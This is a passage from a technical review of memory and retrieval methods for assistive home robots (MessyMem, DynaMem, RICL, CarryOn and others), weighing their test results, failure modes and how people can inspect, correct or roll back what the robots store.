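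Some of the robot's suggestions were impossible, such as putting detergent on top of a washer that had a dryer stacked on it, or taking clothes out of an empty dryer. Better knowledge of the user's preferences would not have prevented either mistake. Aliasghari and Nejat suggest giving the robot a richer description of its surroundings, such as a map of objects and how they relate to one another.

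## Remembering where things are in the home

The robot that offered to put detergent on top of a washer didn't account for the dryer stacked there because it had no object memory, which is a record of where things are in the home. A robot can check this record by going to look, which it can't do with a preference, but the record goes out of date whenever someone moves an object.

Banwasi, Muckelroy and colleagues (2026), in *MessyMem*, describe an object memory that they built at Stanford for a wheeled robot with one arm. Its core is a *scene graph*, a set of entries for objects and furniture, each tied to a position in three dimensions. The entry for a kitchen cabinet holds:

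- a name, such as cabinet_3, and its coordinates
- properties, such as whether the robot can reach it or open it, each with a confidence score and a note of whether the value came from looking or from acting
- the contents, such as a banana and a mug, and the action that revealed them
- what the robot has tried to do there, and whether it worked

The software also links photographs to the entries, because words leave out details such as the name on a cup or how tightly bottles are packed.

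A robot can find a cabinet with its camera, but it usually has to pull the handle to learn whether the cabinet is locked. After each action, an AI model that reads images and text compares pictures taken before, during and after the action. If a drawer is still shut, it may be locked, or the gripper may have missed the handle, in which case the robot should try again. The before and after pictures look the same in both cases, so the model checks the pictures taken during the action to see whether the gripper closed on the handle.

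The robot should record only what it has confirmed. *AGM* (2026), which adds memory to frozen VLAs, reports that advancing a progress record after every attempt, successful or not, can lead to worse performance than keeping no record.

The motions stay the same throughout. On the real robot, they are dynamic movement primitives, like those in Wong and colleagues' feeding robot. They are fitted to a few demonstrations and shifted to wherever the handle or object is.

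### From a locked cabinet to the ketchup

In one simulated test, the robot faces three closed cabinets and has to find a banana. It tries the first cabinet, which is locked, and finds the banana in the second. The next request is to find the ketchup.

1. **Retrieval.** An AI model reads a text catalogue of the stored photographs and makes a shortlist. It then looks at small versions of those pictures and picks a few for the planner.
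2. **Planning.** Another model receives the chosen photographs, the whole scene graph, the current camera view and a list of permitted motions. The first cabinet is locked and the second has no ketchup, so it plans to go to the third, open it and look inside.
3. **Action.** The robot carries out only the first step of the plan, then plans again with whatever it has learned.
4. **Analysis.** Once the robot has opened the third cabinet and looked inside, the model that compares pictures identifies the ketchup.
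5. **Overwriting.** The software adds ketchup to the cabinet's entry. If the entry had listed other contents, the new list would replace the old one, but the old photographs would stay in the store.

### What the memory added

Banwasi and colleagues ran this test and a second one with 50 trials per method. In the second test, two cabinets each contain a bottle of ketchup, one standing clear and the other wedged between other items. The robot sees both bottles while looking for mustard and later has to fetch the one that is easier to reach.

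A third test gave the robot 25 tasks in a row, lasting over three hours, in a kitchen with ten cabinets, three of them locked, and more than 60 objects and pieces of furniture. The robot had to find things, tell similar packages apart, decide where items belonged and answer questions about what it had seen. The figures are the average percentage of each test completed:

| What the robot stores | Two ketchup bottles | Locked cabinet | 25 tasks |
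|---|---|---|---|
| Positions, results of actions and photographs (MessyMem) | 84.0 | 99.0 | 80.0 |
| Positions and results of actions | 58.0 | 88.0 | 65.2 |
| RoboEXP, an earlier scene graph | 53.0 | 70.0 | 51.1 |
| Positions and photographs | 51.0 | 43.0 | 47.9 |
| Positions only | 49.0 | 50.0 | 49.1 |

All the methods used the same planner, object detector and motions, so the differences in their results come from memory alone. Photographs didn't help with the locked cabinet unless the robot also stored the results of its actions, probably because a picture of a closed door doesn't show why it is closed. A method that stored a few selected photographs without positions completed less than 2% of the long test. It was designed for a robot at a table, where everything stays in view.

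The same team built MessyMem, designed the tests and adapted the outside methods to them, so comparing MessyMem with versions of itself that have a part removed is fairer than comparing it with the outside methods. The scores also give little evidence of how well the robot handles objects, because the simulator told it exactly where to grasp. If finding the mustard and fetching the ketchup each count for half the score, 84% could mean that the robot fetched the right bottle in as few as 68% of trials.

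By the end of the long test, the robot had typically stored 9,669 photographs. Retrieval took a median of 8.6 seconds, and what it retrieved had a median age of about an hour. This is good evidence that the memory still works after an afternoon, but a home robot's memory would need to work for months.

The tests on a real robot were much smaller. In an office with three drawer units, one of them locked, the robot had to find scissors, go to a cup labelled "John" and find a game controller. It completed all three tasks in all five trials, taking 10.8 steps on average, compared with 17.0 for the version that didn't store the results of actions. Without photographs, it reached John's cup in only three of five trials. In all six trials of another test, it looked into two drawers of socks and then put a loose sock in the drawer with its match. By the formula used for the 300 bites, five trials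 without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, and six with up to 39%. For safety, an operator had to approve the robot's motions.

### Entries that stay wrong

The object detector can detect only objects on a fixed list, which in the real-robot tests was drawer, cup, chair and sock. The researchers deliberately left out the scissors and the controller, so the robot could record them only as contents or in photographs. The software also learns only from the robot's own actions. Banwasi and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and suggest also analyzing what people do.

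This second limitation matters most in a shared home. In the office test, a person put the game controller in a drawer partway through, but the instruction told the robot about the change. The planner has a written rule that stored contents may be out of date when a new request implies a change, but a visitor who tidies up gives the robot no such hint. Under the planner's rules, a request to find something is also complete once the answer is in the scene graph, so the robot could name the old place without looking.

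An entry marked "locked" may be especially persistent. The model's instructions are to assume that the drawer is locked when the pictures are ambiguous. The real robot's planner then has to treat the whole drawer unit as impossible to open and send the robot elsewhere. If the model was wrong, or if someone later unlocks the drawer, nothing prompts the robot to pull the handle again, so it never gets the evidence that would correct the entry.

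Moving an object can also leave duplicate entries. If a cup reappears across the room, the software creates a new entry for it, and the paper describes no step that deletes the old one.

### Noticing that something has gone

An earlier system, *DynaMem* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024), does delete old entries. It divides space into small cubes and, for each occupied cube, stores a numerical description of what the camera saw there, the time and the latest picture. If the camera later sees a wall through a cube that should contain a cup, the cube must be empty, so the software deletes its entry. It applies this rule only within two metres of the camera, because depth measurements are less reliable further away.

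Liu and colleagues rearranged objects in three rooms and asked a robot using DynaMem to pick up and deliver 30 of them. It succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 30% for a system with a static map. The static-map system failed in 53.3% of trials because it couldn't find an object that had moved, compared with 6.7% for DynaMem.

Deletion was probably not the main reason, since on recorded data the system located 70.6% of objects with deletion and 67.8% without it. Removing a different step lowered the figure to 59.2%. In that step, the software runs an object detector on the latest picture of the chosen place and reports "object not found" if the object isn't in it. The robot can then search for the object, whereas the system with the static map always went to its best match.

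*DREAM* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder problem, in which the object was moved after the robot had located it. When the robot comes within two metres of the remembered place, it looks again. If it detects the object more than half a metre from that place, it discards the old position and plans a new route. It completed 50 of 80 fetch-and-place tasks in four laboratory rooms, compared with 39 of 80 for DynaMem. The 95% ranges overlap, at about 52–72% and 38–60%, so the advantage is plausible but not certain. Robots that can notice a moved object still fail at more than a third of these tasks, partly because they also have to drive, grasp and place.

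### The medicine on the shelf

Suppose the robot has recorded that a bottle of medicine is on the bathroom shelf. While the robot is charging, a visitor moves the bottle to the bedside table. The user then asks for the medicine.

If the shelf is now empty, the robot makes a wasted trip. This is a nuisance, and it could be worse if the user needs the medicine urgently, but the robot can see that the bottle is missing and look elsewhere. Menon, Chenchani and colleagues (2026), in *O-STaR*, give each possible place a score to decide where to look next. A place where the robot finds the object gains 100 points. If the object isn't there, the places it hasn't yet checked share 200 points. With made-up starting scores, the search might go like this:

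| Event | Bathroom shelf | Kitchen table | Bedside table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 300 (75%) | 60 (15%) | 40 (10%) |
| Not on the shelf | 300 (50%) | 160 (27%) | 140 (23%) |
| Not on the kitchen table | 300 (38%) | 160 (20%) | 340 (43%) |
| Found at the bedside | 300 (33%) | 160 (18%) | 440 (49%) |

A robot that remembers finding an object at the bedside will start its next search there. In simulation, this method found 94% of objects in three households over 60 days, compared with 69% for an LLM's fixed ranking of likely places. Over five days, it found 87% in homes with one or two residents, compared with 77% for the fixed ranking, and 69% in homes with three or four, compared with 62%. A real robot found the object in 13 of 15 searches, but that experiment compared ways of pointing the camera, so the evidence for the memory comes from simulation.

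The shelf keeps its 300 points, which is useful if the visitor leaves and the medicine goes back there. In *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, Wang and Srivastava (2026) studied what a robot loses when it overwrites old memories. In their simulated homes, a resident falls ill for ten days, recovers and later falls ill again. On the first day of illness, every method they tracked chose the right room first for only about a third of the questions about objects that had moved.

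The methods differed in how much accuracy they lost when the illness returned. A simple rule that kept every room where the robot had seen an object lost 59 percentage points on the first day of the first illness, but only 31 on the first day of the second. Two methods in which an LLM rewrote its notes each night lost nearly as much the second time as the first. In one case, the LLM noted that a glass had moved to the bedroom, then removed the bedroom from the note once the resident had recovered. This comparison covers only three households, with a few questions in each. However, when Wang and Srivastava deleted the sightings from the first illness, the simple rule lost its advantage. Keeping all the sightings took less than 75 kilobytes a day, so there is little reason to erase them. MessyMem overwrites its list of contents but keeps the old photographs, so it retains at least some of the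 evidence.

### A similar bottle in the same place

Now suppose the visitor left their own medicine on the shelf, in a similar bottle. A detector that looks for "medicine bottle" finds one in the expected place, so the robot brings the wrong medicine. Looking again on arrival doesn't catch the mistake, because there is a medicine bottle on the shelf. The stored photograph could make matters worse, because it shows the right label in that spot last week.

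Before the robot closes its gripper on a medicine bottle, it has to take a new picture, read the name and strength on the label and compare them with the user's prescription, so that it doesn't pick up the wrong medicine. If it can't read the label, it should stop and ask. O-STaR doesn't help with this because it assumes that the home contains exactly one of whatever the robot is looking for.

Current systems are not reliable enough to find the right object without a person's help. Yan and colleagues tested their system on scenes that deliberately included look-alikes, such as peppers of different colours. Adding an AI model that checked a picture of each candidate and accepted or rejected it raised the success rate on 100 queries from 77% to 83%. *FARM* (2026) tested descriptions such as "the tall lamp below the dartboard" on three sets of large or complicated scenes. The system's first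 choice was correct for 35.9%, 7.9% and 24.2% of the queries. A bathroom shelf is much simpler than a house with 42 lamps, but the paper also reports that the system can choose a similar object whose position fits the description less well.

Suppose a similar bottle is in the remembered place on one trip in 50, and the identity check wrongly accepts it one time in ten. The robot then brings the wrong medicine once in 500 trips, or about every eight months at two trips a day. That error rate would be fine for a favourite mug, but for medicine a printed code on the bottle would be safer, because ordinary software can compare it with a stored number and reject anything that doesn't match exactly. The user or a caregiver should still read the label, since the code identifies only the bottle, not its contents.

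### What a person can correct

A person can correct or delete one wrong entry and keep the rest, as with a list of preferences. If the user says the medicine is now by the bed, the robot can also look there to confirm the change.

Before the robot moves, software can check that an entry names a real cabinet and that its position is inside the home and within reach, but not that the bottle is still there. Users can predict where the robot will look first if a screen shows them the entry and its age. DynaMem stores the time of the latest sighting, but Banwasi and colleagues' example entry has only the time of the first. Adding the latest would be a small change and would let a user see that nobody has checked the shelf for three weeks. The photographs are harder to supervise because nobody will look through nearly 10,000 of them. Some may also show things that people keep in drawers for privacy.

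Software that updates the memory can also undo a person's correction. In eight runs, Wang and Srivastava told an LLM that a resident was ill and staying at home. The LLM predicted well where the resident's belongings would now be. For 47 of 59 questions, the item was in a room it had named. But in seven of the runs, it later stopped taking the illness into account, in one case after a single sighting of the resident in the office. *CarryOn* also updates its memory from what the robot observes, and any such system needs a rule for when observations conflict with what a person has said. A sensible rule would let the robot question what a person has told it but require it to ask before deleting that information.

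### Knowing where the cup is, but not how to hold it

An object memory changes where a robot goes and which of its motions it uses, but not how it performs them. MessyMem let the robot avoid a locked cabinet but didn't enable it to unlock one. It also helped the robot choose a ketchup bottle with clear space around it over one wedged between other items, but didn't make the robot better at reaching the wedged bottle. Gao and colleagues similarly point out that a robot can recognize a new cup without knowing how to grip it. An entry might record that a mug is full, but the robot will carry it just as fast unless the carrying skill has a speed setting that the planner can lower.

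When Liu and colleagues tested DynaMem in two New York apartments, the robot completed 9 of 17 tasks. Only two of the eight failures came from not finding the object or confusing it with another. In two more, the robot stopped in a bad position for grasping, and in the other four it failed to handle or place the object. At least four of the eight failures would still have happened with a perfect record of where everything was. To gain a new grasp from its memory, a robot would have to store recordings of motions as well as object locations.

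## Stored demonstrations retrieved by a frozen network

A recording of someone picking up a mug can show a robot how to grasp it, which is information that an object memory lacks. Recordings can also capture preferences that are hard to put into words. Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, gives the example of putting away groceries, where a person may like the labels arranged a certain way and the jars pushed against one side of the fridge.

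In this design, c holds stored demonstrations. While the robot works, software finds the recorded moments that most resemble the current one and gives them to a frozen VLA as examples.

### Training once to use examples

LLMs can pick up a pattern from a few examples in their input, an ability called *in-context learning*. TidyBot used it to work out a rule from four garments. Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2025) say in *RICL* ("re-training for in-context learning") that VLAs don't acquire this ability from their usual training, so an engineer has to add it.

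The researchers started with π0-FAST-DROID, a VLA trained on recordings of one type of robot arm in many laboratories. They recorded 400 new demonstrations, 20 for each of 20 simple tasks such as moving a cup to the left. For each moment in a demonstration, the software found four similar moments in the other 19 demonstrations of that task. The network then learned to predict the recorded motion from the current images and the four examples. This training changed the language-model part of the network but not the part that processes images.

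The network is retrained once, before the robot reaches any user, and every customer gets the same new weights θ. The manufacturer should therefore test the retrained network. After that, the weights stay fixed. To add a task, someone steers the robot through it about 20 times and saves the recordings.

The extra training doesn't seem to have done much harm. With irrelevant examples in the store, the network succeeded 80% of the time on three familiar tasks, the same as the original VLA.

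### Finding four examples and blending in the nearest

The robot repeats the following steps several times a second or less often, depending on how much of each planned motion it carries out:

1. An image network called DINOv2 turns the picture from the top camera into a list of numbers.
2. The software compares this list with the list for every stored picture and retrieves the four nearest moments.
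3. The VLA receives the four examples, nearest first, followed by the current images and the instruction. Each example contains three camera images, the position of the arm and the next second of recorded motion.
4. The VLA proposes the next second of motion, which is 15 small steps. A blending rule combines this proposal with the motion from the nearest example.
5. The robot carries out the first three steps, or eight once it is about to grip something, and starts again.

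The blending rule is

e^(−λd) × (retrieved action) + (1 − e^(−λd)) × (network's output)

where d is the distance between the current picture and the nearest stored one, and λ determines how quickly the retrieved action loses influence as the distance grows. Sridhar and colleagues set λ to 10, which gives these shares:

| Distance d | Retrieved action | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | e^(−0.5) = 61% | 39% |
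| 0.1 | e^(−1) = 37% | 63% |
| 0.5 | e^(−5) = 0.7% | 99.3% |

This VLA encodes motions as symbols and, for each place in the code, gives every possible symbol a probability. The rule treats the recorded symbol as 100% probable and mixes that with the network's probabilities, rather than averaging two paths through the air. If the software then picks the most probable symbol, it always picks the recorded one when the retrieved action's share is above 50%, which happens at any distance below about 0.07. At 0.05, the robot therefore replays the recording whatever the network's output. At 0.1, the software picks a different symbol only if the network rates it at least 58 percentage points more probable than the recorded one. At 0.5, the recording matters only as one of the examples in the network's input.

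Under the rule, the network controls the robot when no stored demonstration resembles the scene, even though the network's behaviour is least certain in unfamiliar scenes. Designers could easily set a maximum distance between the scene and the nearest stored demonstration, beyond which the robot stops and asks for help.

A small distance can also mislead, because it is measured between whole pictures. If a cup stands 3 cm to the left of its recorded position, the picture hardly changes, but a gripper repeating the recorded motion may miss the cup.

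### What 20 recordings achieved

Sridhar and colleagues tested each network ten times on each of eight tasks with unfamiliar objects or motions. The tasks included dragging a squeegee, pushing down a toaster's lever, opening a low cupboard door and moving an idli plate, which has hollows for steaming rice cakes.

| Network | Use of the 20 new recordings | Complete success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VLA | none | 2.5% (2 of 80 runs) |
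| Retrieval VLA | stored as examples | 31.25% (25 of 80) |
| Ordinary VLA | retraining | 31.67% (19 of 60) |
| Retrieval VLA | retraining and stored as examples | 61.67% (37 of 60) |

The retraining figures cover only six tasks, because the researchers didn't retrain either network for the two kitchen-sink tasks. Results for single tasks are very uncertain, since three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 11% to 60%.

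The rise from 2.5% to 31.25% suggests that a network with fixed weights can gain abilities from stored recordings. The robot also got further in the runs it failed. It reached up to 83.75% of the intermediate stages, compared with 21.25% for the ordinary VLA, so it usually went to the right object and then failed at the grasp or later. But some of the improvement may come from the 400 earlier demonstrations, because the researchers made them with the same type of robot in their own laboratory. Testing the retrieval VLA on the new tasks with irrelevant examples would have separated the two effects.

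Retraining the ordinary VLA did no better than storing the recordings. This is only a rough tie, because the two sets of tasks differ and the 95% ranges are wide (22–42% for storing and 21–44% for retraining). Still, the results give no sign that keeping the weights fixed hurt performance compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same 20 recordings.

The retrieval VLA succeeded about twice as often when it was itself retrained, so a manufacturer that insists on frozen weights gives up roughly 30 percentage points of success on these tasks. In return, it doesn't have to validate new weights for every customer or risk the network forgetting other tasks. Neither version is ready for someone who depends on it, since even the retrained one failed more than a third of the time.

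The frozen version also needs enough recordings. With only five, it began to behave like the ordinary VLA, and in one run it moved an apple instead of the plate. Sridhar and colleagues say it can't learn tasks far beyond what the base VLA can do, such as a forehand with a tennis racket. It also fails when the recordings differ greatly from the current scene or camera angle. That would be a problem on a wheelchair if the camera moves whenever the user tilts the seat.

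### When the retrieved example is for another task

In RICL's tests, the robot had only recordings of the task at hand. A home robot would have recordings of many tasks and could retrieve the wrong ones. Liu, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Retrieval Help?*, studied this problem in simulation with 25 tasks, ten scenes per task and a shared store holding 20 demonstrations of each task.

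| How the software chooses examples | Complete success | Same task, on recorded states | Same task, on states the robot reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 40.0% | 87.2% | 51.8% |
| Picture and arm position | 36.8% | 87.9% | 48.9% |
| Features from the VLA itself | 40.4% | 83.1% | 38.7% |
| At random | 26.0% | 4.0% | 4.1% |

The last two columns give the share of retrieved examples that came from the right task. For picture matching, this share was 87% on states taken from expert recordings but only 52% on states the robot reached by itself. Small errors presumably carry the robot into positions that no recording covers, so the nearest picture may come from another task. A manufacturer that tests retrieval only on expert recordings will therefore overestimate how well it works in a moving robot.

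The differences between the three matching methods are too small to mean much. Surprisingly, the robot succeeded in 26% of runs with random examples, which suggests that much of the network's behavior doesn't depend on relevant examples. This strengthens the suspicion that RICL's earlier training accounts for part of its improvement. Liu and colleagues omitted the blending rule and excluded any task on which the robot had failed in all ten preliminary runs, so 40% is probably too high an estimate for new tasks in general.

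The software was particularly likely to confuse tasks with similar scenes but different goals. When the instruction was to put a black bowl in the bottom drawer of a cabinet, it mostly retrieved examples of putting the bowl on top of the cabinet, and vice versa. The runs that Liu and colleagues show succeeded anyway, probably because the network also received the instruction. It would be safer not to depend on this in a home, because lifting a cup to put it away looks much like lifting it to give someone a drink until the arm turns towards the person's face.

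Filtering the store by task before comparing pictures would prevent the confusion, but it would also exclude useful examples. In one successful run, the robot drew on recordings of soup and tomato sauce to put milk in a basket. A sensible compromise might be to let tasks share examples for picking things up but require an exact task match for anything that happens near a person.

### Matching the stage of the task

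Two moments in a task can look alike but require different motions. For example, a plate looks much the same halfway through wiping as it does near the end. To account for this, Macesanu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VICTR*, trained a second network to estimate task progress from 0 to 1 by comparing the current view with a reference recording. The robot then retrieves the stored moment with the closest progress score.

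They tested this at New York University on a two-armed robot with π0.5, the VLA that failed to recognize the stove's "hot plate". On eight unfamiliar tasks, with ten recordings and ten runs per task, the robot succeeded in 6.2% of runs without examples, 15.0% (12 of 80) with examples matched by picture and 23.8% (19 of 80) with examples matched by progress. Matching by progress is probably better, but so few runs can't establish that with certainty.

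These figures are for a version without RICL's blending rule. With the rule, the robot succeeded only 0.5% of the time. Macesanu and colleagues suggest that the retrieved motion is unreliable when the objects are not where they were in the recording. In simulation, the rule made almost no difference to the older VLA that RICL used, but it lowered π0.5's success rate from 41.2% to 26.2%. A rule that works with one base policy may make a newer one perform worse, so updating the base policy means testing the whole combination again.

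*ICI-VLA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes further by matching examples to both the stage of the task and the motion. An AI model first cuts long recordings into short labelled pieces, such as pushing a drawer closed. A retrieval network then learns which pieces contain similar movements, using a method that can compare movements made at different speeds. While the robot is working, the retrieval network uses only the current images, arm position and instruction to supply three examples. The examples change as the task moves from opening a drawer to putting a bowl in it.

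Yang and colleagues found that good examples can make a robot perform worse if its network hasn't learned how to use them. On one simulated benchmark, the underlying network succeeded 94.5% of the time without examples. Adding examples lowered the rate to 71.5%, but adding them along with a special training step raised it to 97.7%. The step hides parts of the correct motion during training. The researchers hypothesize that the network then can't rely on continuing a sequence of numbers and has to make more use of the scene.

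On a real two-armed robot, the finished system succeeded in 83.2% of 1,000 trials, compared with 63.0% for the underlying network. With so many trials, the 95% range is only 81–85%, so this is much stronger evidence than RICL's ten runs per task, though for a different claim. The objects, layouts and instructions were new, but the network had already practised the tasks (grasping, placing things in drawers and sorting) in training. The result therefore shows that examples help with familiar kinds of task in new arrangements, but not that a caregiver could add a new kind of task by recording it.

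### Learning from a single demonstration

Some newer networks need far fewer recordings. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a network released in August 2026 that can follow one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. The network had a very large amount of ordinary training on physical tasks, but no special training in following demonstrations. With its weights fixed, it averaged 59% success across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. After ten small updates to the weights, using five minutes of data per task, the average was 83%.

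Skild AI's *Introducing S1*, from the same month, describes a network that takes a video of a person doing the task as input. With fixed weights and one video, it completed 66% of the steps in unfamiliar tasks. A comparable network that takes written instructions completed 9%. That network needed retraining on about 380 demonstrations to match the video-based one, and it reached 86% with 2,000.

The 66% success rate is for single steps, because people intervened after failures so that the robot could attempt the rest of the task. If each step succeeded independently at that rate, the robot would finish a five-step task without help 13% of the time. The real figure may be higher, because the robot can sometimes recover from its mistakes.

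In both cases, retraining still gained 20 percentage points or more. This gap is smaller than RICL's, but the comparisons use different tasks and amounts of data, so they don't show that the gap is closing.

General-purpose AI models can also use recorded demonstrations, although not yet very effectively. Macesanu and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the same ten demonstrations that their own system used. It put a square on a peg in one of five attempts, both with and without the demonstrations, and never finished a sorting task. It understood the scenes well but had trouble with fine control, such as choosing a grasp to suit an object's shape.

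### Frozen weights do not mean frozen behaviour

The strategy of keeping the weights θ fixed and changing c faces a serious objection. Fixed weights guarantee only that the network responds in the same way to the same input. If c is part of the input, changing it can produce behaviour that nobody has seen before.

In all 20 of RICL's recordings of the idli plate, the gripper dipped into the hollows and moved the plate to the right. In some test runs, the robot instead went to the left of the plate, closed its gripper and pushed, which no stored demonstration showed. Sridhar and colleagues think the examples drew out something the base VLA had already learned, and they saw a similar effect with the toaster.

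Pushing an empty plate instead of lifting it is harmless, but the difference would matter with a full bowl of soup. A test that checks only the plate's final position would count the push as a success. Testing the base VLA alone would probably not have revealed the push either, because that model hardly ever completed these tasks.

The newer networks improvise more, and their makers present this as a strength. When Generalist AI gave GEN-1.5 separate demonstrations of unzipping a pouch and taking money out of it, the robot joined them with movements that were in neither demonstration. Given a video of someone filling a glass with juice, S1 only topped up its own glass, which was already nearly full. This is sensible in most kitchens, but if a caregiver is measuring how much someone drinks, the robot has changed the amount without asking.

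The number of possible inputs also makes the store impossible to test exhaustively. Twenty ten-second recordings, with 15 moments per second, would hold 3,000 moments, which form about 80 trillion ordered sets of four. Most of these sets would never occur, but nobody can list the ones that will. Adding another recording can also change which examples the robot retrieves in situations where it used to work well.

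Completing 300 runs without a failure using one set of stored demonstrations does not bound the failure rate with another set, much as it would not bound the rate after a change to the network's weights.

### Can people control the store instead?

Recordings are arguably easier to control than weights, because people can inspect the stored recordings, limit what is added and restore an earlier version if something goes wrong. These measures differ in how well they work.

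Inspecting a small store is practical for a caregiver, who could watch 20 ten-second recordings in under four minutes. The library that Yang and colleagues built has about 139,659 pieces, which would take nearly 400 hours to watch at ten seconds each. *StellaVLA* (2026) converts a retrieved demonstration into a plan of subtasks and movements before the fixed policy uses it, which could make the examples easier to read.

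But even someone who inspected RICL's entire store would not have predicted the push. In *RA-VLA*, Jang, Jeon and colleagues (2026) measured how much a network's output depends on its retrieved examples by replacing them with random ones. In their version of RICL, this changed the network's proposed motion by only about 8%, not counting the effect of the blending rule. The motion depended mostly on what the network had learned in training, which can't be seen in the store.

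Jang and colleagues then trained their own network to depend more on its examples. The change in output rose from about 4% to 36%, and success on one group of simulated tasks rose from 10% to 53%. This makes inspecting the store more informative, because its contents have more effect on what the robot does. It also makes a bad recording more dangerous, and Jang and colleagues warn that someone could plant a harmful one.

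The software could accept recordings only from approved people, filter them by task and refuse to move if the nearest match is too distant. These rules can help, but none of them limits the resulting motion. RICL's behaviour would be easy to predict only if it replayed the nearest recording exactly. Sridhar and colleagues tried this on three of the simpler tasks, and it did so badly that they left it out of the harder ones. The network is useful because it departs from the recordings, which also makes it hard to predict.

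*Retrieve, Don't Retrain* offers a possible compromise. Its network treats the retrieved motion as a rough plan and only corrects it. A designer could cap the correction at, say, 2 cm, so the planned motion stays close to one a person has recorded and reviewed. But if the cup stood 5 cm from its recorded position, the robot couldn't reach it without another recording. The cap also wouldn't stop the robot from retrieving a recording of the wrong task.

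The strongest argument for this approach is that changes are easy to undo. If a new recorded demonstration causes trouble, a person can delete just that recording, which restores the earlier store exactly. Because the network's weights never changed, it will then respond to each situation as it did before, apart from any randomness in how it chooses motions.

Rollback can't undo a mistake the robot has already made, such as spilling soup, and it still depends on somebody noticing the problem and working out which recording caused it. To make the cause traceable, the robot would need to log which recordings it retrieved at each moment and how closely they matched the situation. Deleting several recordings can also leave too few, and RICL moved the apple when it had only five.

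Editing the stored demonstrations is a good way to correct a robot after a mistake, but it gives little assurance beforehand that a motion will be safe. Engineers who add demonstrations need to test the robot again with the updated store, and the robot needs limits on force, speed and position that apply regardless of the network's output.

### Who makes the recordings

RICL needs someone to steer the robot through each new task, and the people who would benefit most are often the least able to do this. For CR2, guiding an arm smoothly through a task 20 times with the nose tracker would be exhausting, if it were possible at all. Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that collecting demonstrations for every new task and setting is impractical at scale.

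A caregiver or technician could record the demonstrations instead. If each recording takes two minutes, including putting everything back, 20 recordings for one task take 40 minutes, and ten tasks take nearly seven hours. That time may be worthwhile for something the robot will do every day, but not for an occasional chore.

The newer systems make demonstrations much easier to provide. For Generalist AI's system, a person can record them with a pair of handheld grippers, without a robot. For S1, someone recorded a video of their hands potting a plant. The robot began the task 11 minutes after the recording started, not counting the 22 minutes spent setting up the scene.

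A caregiver's recorded demonstration shows how the caregiver does the task, which may not be how the user wants it done. A caregiver who has never been fed by another person may not know when a cup feels too close or comes in too fast. The user should direct the recording, then watch the result and decide whether to keep it.

Copying a demonstration exactly can also conflict with pursuing its goal. Paxton values demonstrations because they show exactly how someone likes a thing done. Skild AI reports that S1 treats a demonstration as a goal rather than a path to copy, and sometimes improves on it. When the demonstrator dropped an egg too early and made a mess, S1 put the egg in with a controlled movement. But a network might equally "correct" an odd way of holding a cup that the user needs because of a weak lip. A preference note explaining the reason could help, if the network also follows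 notes.

Users could contribute demonstrations without steering the robot if it saved its own successful attempts. GEN-1.5 can already use recordings of the robot as demonstrations. CR2 could watch the robot fetch a cup and press a button on the iPad to keep that attempt as an example. The user would need to see a replay from a useful angle before approving it, because otherwise the robot could save an unexpected push as part of the example. Users should be able to delete an example just as easily, with the same button or nose tracker, so that they don't have to wait for a caregiver to remove a motion that hurts.

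## A frozen policy surrounded by memory, a motion check and recovery skills

If nobody can predict a network's motions from its stored examples, a separate program can check each motion before the arm makes it. *CarryOn*, from October 2026, describes a one-armed robot with such a check. A frozen VLA produces the motions, and an action filter checks them. The robot also has an object memory, a planner that reads preference notes, and recovery skills that take over when it drops something.

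The VLA never receives the notes. The planner, an AI model that reads images and text, turns the user's request into short instructions for the VLA. It must copy each instruction word for word from a list, because a VLA may fail on a phrasing it wasn't trained on, as π0.5 did with the "hot plate". Another AI model, the judge, checks the camera images and reports whether each step has worked.

### Lunch for a vegetarian

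In the main demonstration, the robot has two text files. The user's profile records a vegetarian diet, which the user mentioned in an earlier conversation. The scene file lists a carrot in a frying pan under a pink lid. The user says only, "Serve me food."

1. The planner reads both files and sends the instruction to open the lid. It can't yet plan to pick up the carrot, because the entry shows only what was there when the robot wrote it. The planner's own instructions put it this way: "an entry licenses the look, not the grab".
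2. Once the lid is off, the judge describes what was under it. Its instructions are to describe the contents as if to someone who doesn't know what the robot is looking for, so that it doesn't report a carrot merely because it expects one.
3. If the pan holds a carrot, the planner sends the instruction to put it in the bowl.
4. If the pan holds meat, the planner replaces the carrot in the scene file with meat and declines to serve anything.

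The researchers show one run of each outcome. In the carrot run, the filter also kept the arm clear of a rice cooker, and when an operator made the robot drop the carrot, the robot used a recovery skill to pick it up again.

Looking before deciding matters because a VLA can be hard to redirect once it has started. *Heed* (Yardımcı, 2026) changed the instruction partway through a scene and counted how often two VLAs completed the new task. One did so in 96 of 2,160 episodes and the other, π0.5, in 18. If the planner had told the VLA to serve the food under the lid and corrected itself only on seeing meat, the meat might well have reached the bowl. CarryOn's planner refuses by not sending the next instruction.

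Ordinary code enforces part of this procedure. It rejects any plan in which a later step depends on what the robot has yet to see, and any plan that doesn't record what the robot has just found. But no code checks the food against the diet. The planner model does that by reading the profile, so the refusal is only as reliable as the model is at following the profile.

### What the planner got right

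The researchers tested the planner on a real robot by counting how many of the instructions it sent were correct, whether or not the arm then carried them out:

| Task | What the robot had to go on | Correct instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Make a sandwich | preference stated in the request | 24 of 24 |
| Make a sandwich | remembered preference | 24 of 24 |
| Make a sandwich | preference that the user had since changed | 20 of 24 |
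| Pack for an activity | one user's profile | 16 of 16 |
| Pack for an activity | the same profile without habits | 16 of 20 |
| Pack for an activity | two users' profiles | 16 of 18 |
| Find a hidden ingredient | remembered location | 12 of 12 |
| Find a hidden ingredient | no record | 8 of 10 |
| Find a hidden ingredient | out-of-date location | 9 of 12 |

These are small tests. A sandwich takes three or four instructions, so 24 instructions make only six to eight sandwiches, and the four errors could all come from one or two of them. Still, the planner got all 52 instructions right with a single, current memory, but only 45 of 54 when a preference had changed, an object had moved or a second user had a profile. Using a memory seems to be easier for the planner than revising it or keeping it separate from another user's.

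CarryOn gives the planner every user's profile and instructs it to use only the right one. Ordinary code could instead supply only the profile of the person asking, so that the planner couldn't confuse two users' profiles. The robot would still have to know who is asking.

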